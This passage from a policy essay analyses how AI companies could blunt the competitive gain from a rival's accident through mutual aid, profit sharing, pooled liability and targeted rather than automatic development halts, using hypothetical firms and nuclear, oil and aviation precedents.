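Companies can promise in advance to help a competitor in trouble. Nuclear companies lend one another experts through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, four oil companies committed $1 billion to a joint venture for equipment that could contain a similar blowout, and they planned to let other companies use it for a fee. The oil spill commission worried that the venture might run short of money as memories of the spill faded, which had happened to an earlier venture. It also noted that the new equipment was designed for another accident like Deepwater Horizon.

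AI companies could set up a joint emergency team, or agree to serve a rival's customers temporarily. If Birch had to withdraw its dosing system for a month, Alder could serve Birch's hospital customers during that time and return them afterwards. Patients would be safer, and Alder would gain much less from the withdrawal. But hospitals should be free to leave Birch permanently if they no longer trust it, or Birch would have less reason to be careful.

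OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in its 2018 charter. It would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival met those conditions, so the rival could not rely on the promise.

Sharing profits would reduce the gain directly. In the example, Alder captures $3 billion of Birch's business, so it would have to give up about 63% of that, or $1.9 billion, to break even. The Windfall Clause, proposed by Oxford researchers in 2020, would have AI companies promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. It would make winning the race less valuable, but a few billion dollars of hospital contracts would probably fall below its threshold. Taking most of Alder's profit on new customers would also discourage it from expanding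 when hospitals urgently needed a replacement.

Competition law is likely to be a serious obstacle to sharing profits, because competitors who share them have little reason to compete. Sharing failure reports is easier to defend, but regulators might still object if the reports revealed prices or release dates. INPO keeps data about power markets out of its exchanges. The oil spill commission thought oil companies would need assurances that nobody would later treat their safety work as a breach of competition law. AI companies would probably need similar protection, limited to safety information so that they could not use the protection to fix prices or keep newcomers out.

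### Actors outside the pool

None of these rules removes the gain for a company that stays outside them. If Birch has an accident, Alder pays into the pool while an outsider wins some of Birch's hospitals and pays nothing. Short sellers would also gain, and might bet against every member of the pool.

Nuclear power mostly avoids this problem because nobody can run a reactor without a federal licence, and the regulator requires the operators of all large reactors to take part. But operators owe no retrospective premiums for reactors below 100 megawatts. Place also told Gallier that INPO had had little contact with some of the companies designing very small reactors. Others were reluctant to share their designs, so INPO was preparing confidentiality agreements with them.

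A government could require any AI company that sells in its market to join the pool. That would cover many foreign developers, but not a state's secret project or someone running an open-weight model at home. The rules for non-members described earlier would therefore matter as much for a pool as for a treaty.

### Why automatic halts are risky

Some agreements might require every member to stop development after any member has a serious accident. Alder would then gain no lead time, since it would have to stop along with Birch, and researchers would have time to look for the same fault elsewhere. The rule would also make the accident much more valuable to an outsider.

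Suppose Dogwood, a company outside the agreement, is nine months behind all five members. If Birch alone stops for six months, Dogwood gets closer to Birch but stays nine months behind the other four. If all five stop for six months, Dogwood ends up three months behind the leaders, and a second six-month halt would put it three months ahead. If Dogwood values each month gained on the leaders at $300 million, the first halt is worth $1.8 billion to it, on top of any customers it wins from Birch.

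Dogwood might not act on that incentive. But it could exaggerate a minor failure, for example by leaking a test result without its context, or try to cause an accident through a cyberattack. Breaking into the member with the weakest security would be enough to stop all five. The extremists in Rwanda had a similar plan for driving out the UN's peacekeepers.

Halts could also be frequent without foul play. If each of the five members has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is about 23%. Members would have strong reasons to hide accidents, and they might leave the agreement after one or two false alarms.

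Pooled liability is less vulnerable to this because members lose money instead of time. An outsider would still benefit if its rivals each paid $1 billion, but those rivals could keep working.

Members could reduce the danger by letting an independent body check the evidence and decide whether to call a halt. That would make it harder to exaggerate an accident, but it would not stop someone from deliberately causing a real one. Ending the halt early in cases of sabotage would help only if investigators found the sabotage in time.

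A narrower halt would help more. In 2019 regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, but airlines kept flying other aircraft. An AI agreement could stop only systems likely to share Birch's fault, and let each member resume as soon as it showed that its system didn't have the fault. If that took Alder two weeks, Dogwood would gain two weeks on Alder instead of six months. But Alder would regain some of its lead over Birch, so the members would still need a pool or another way to reduce that gain.
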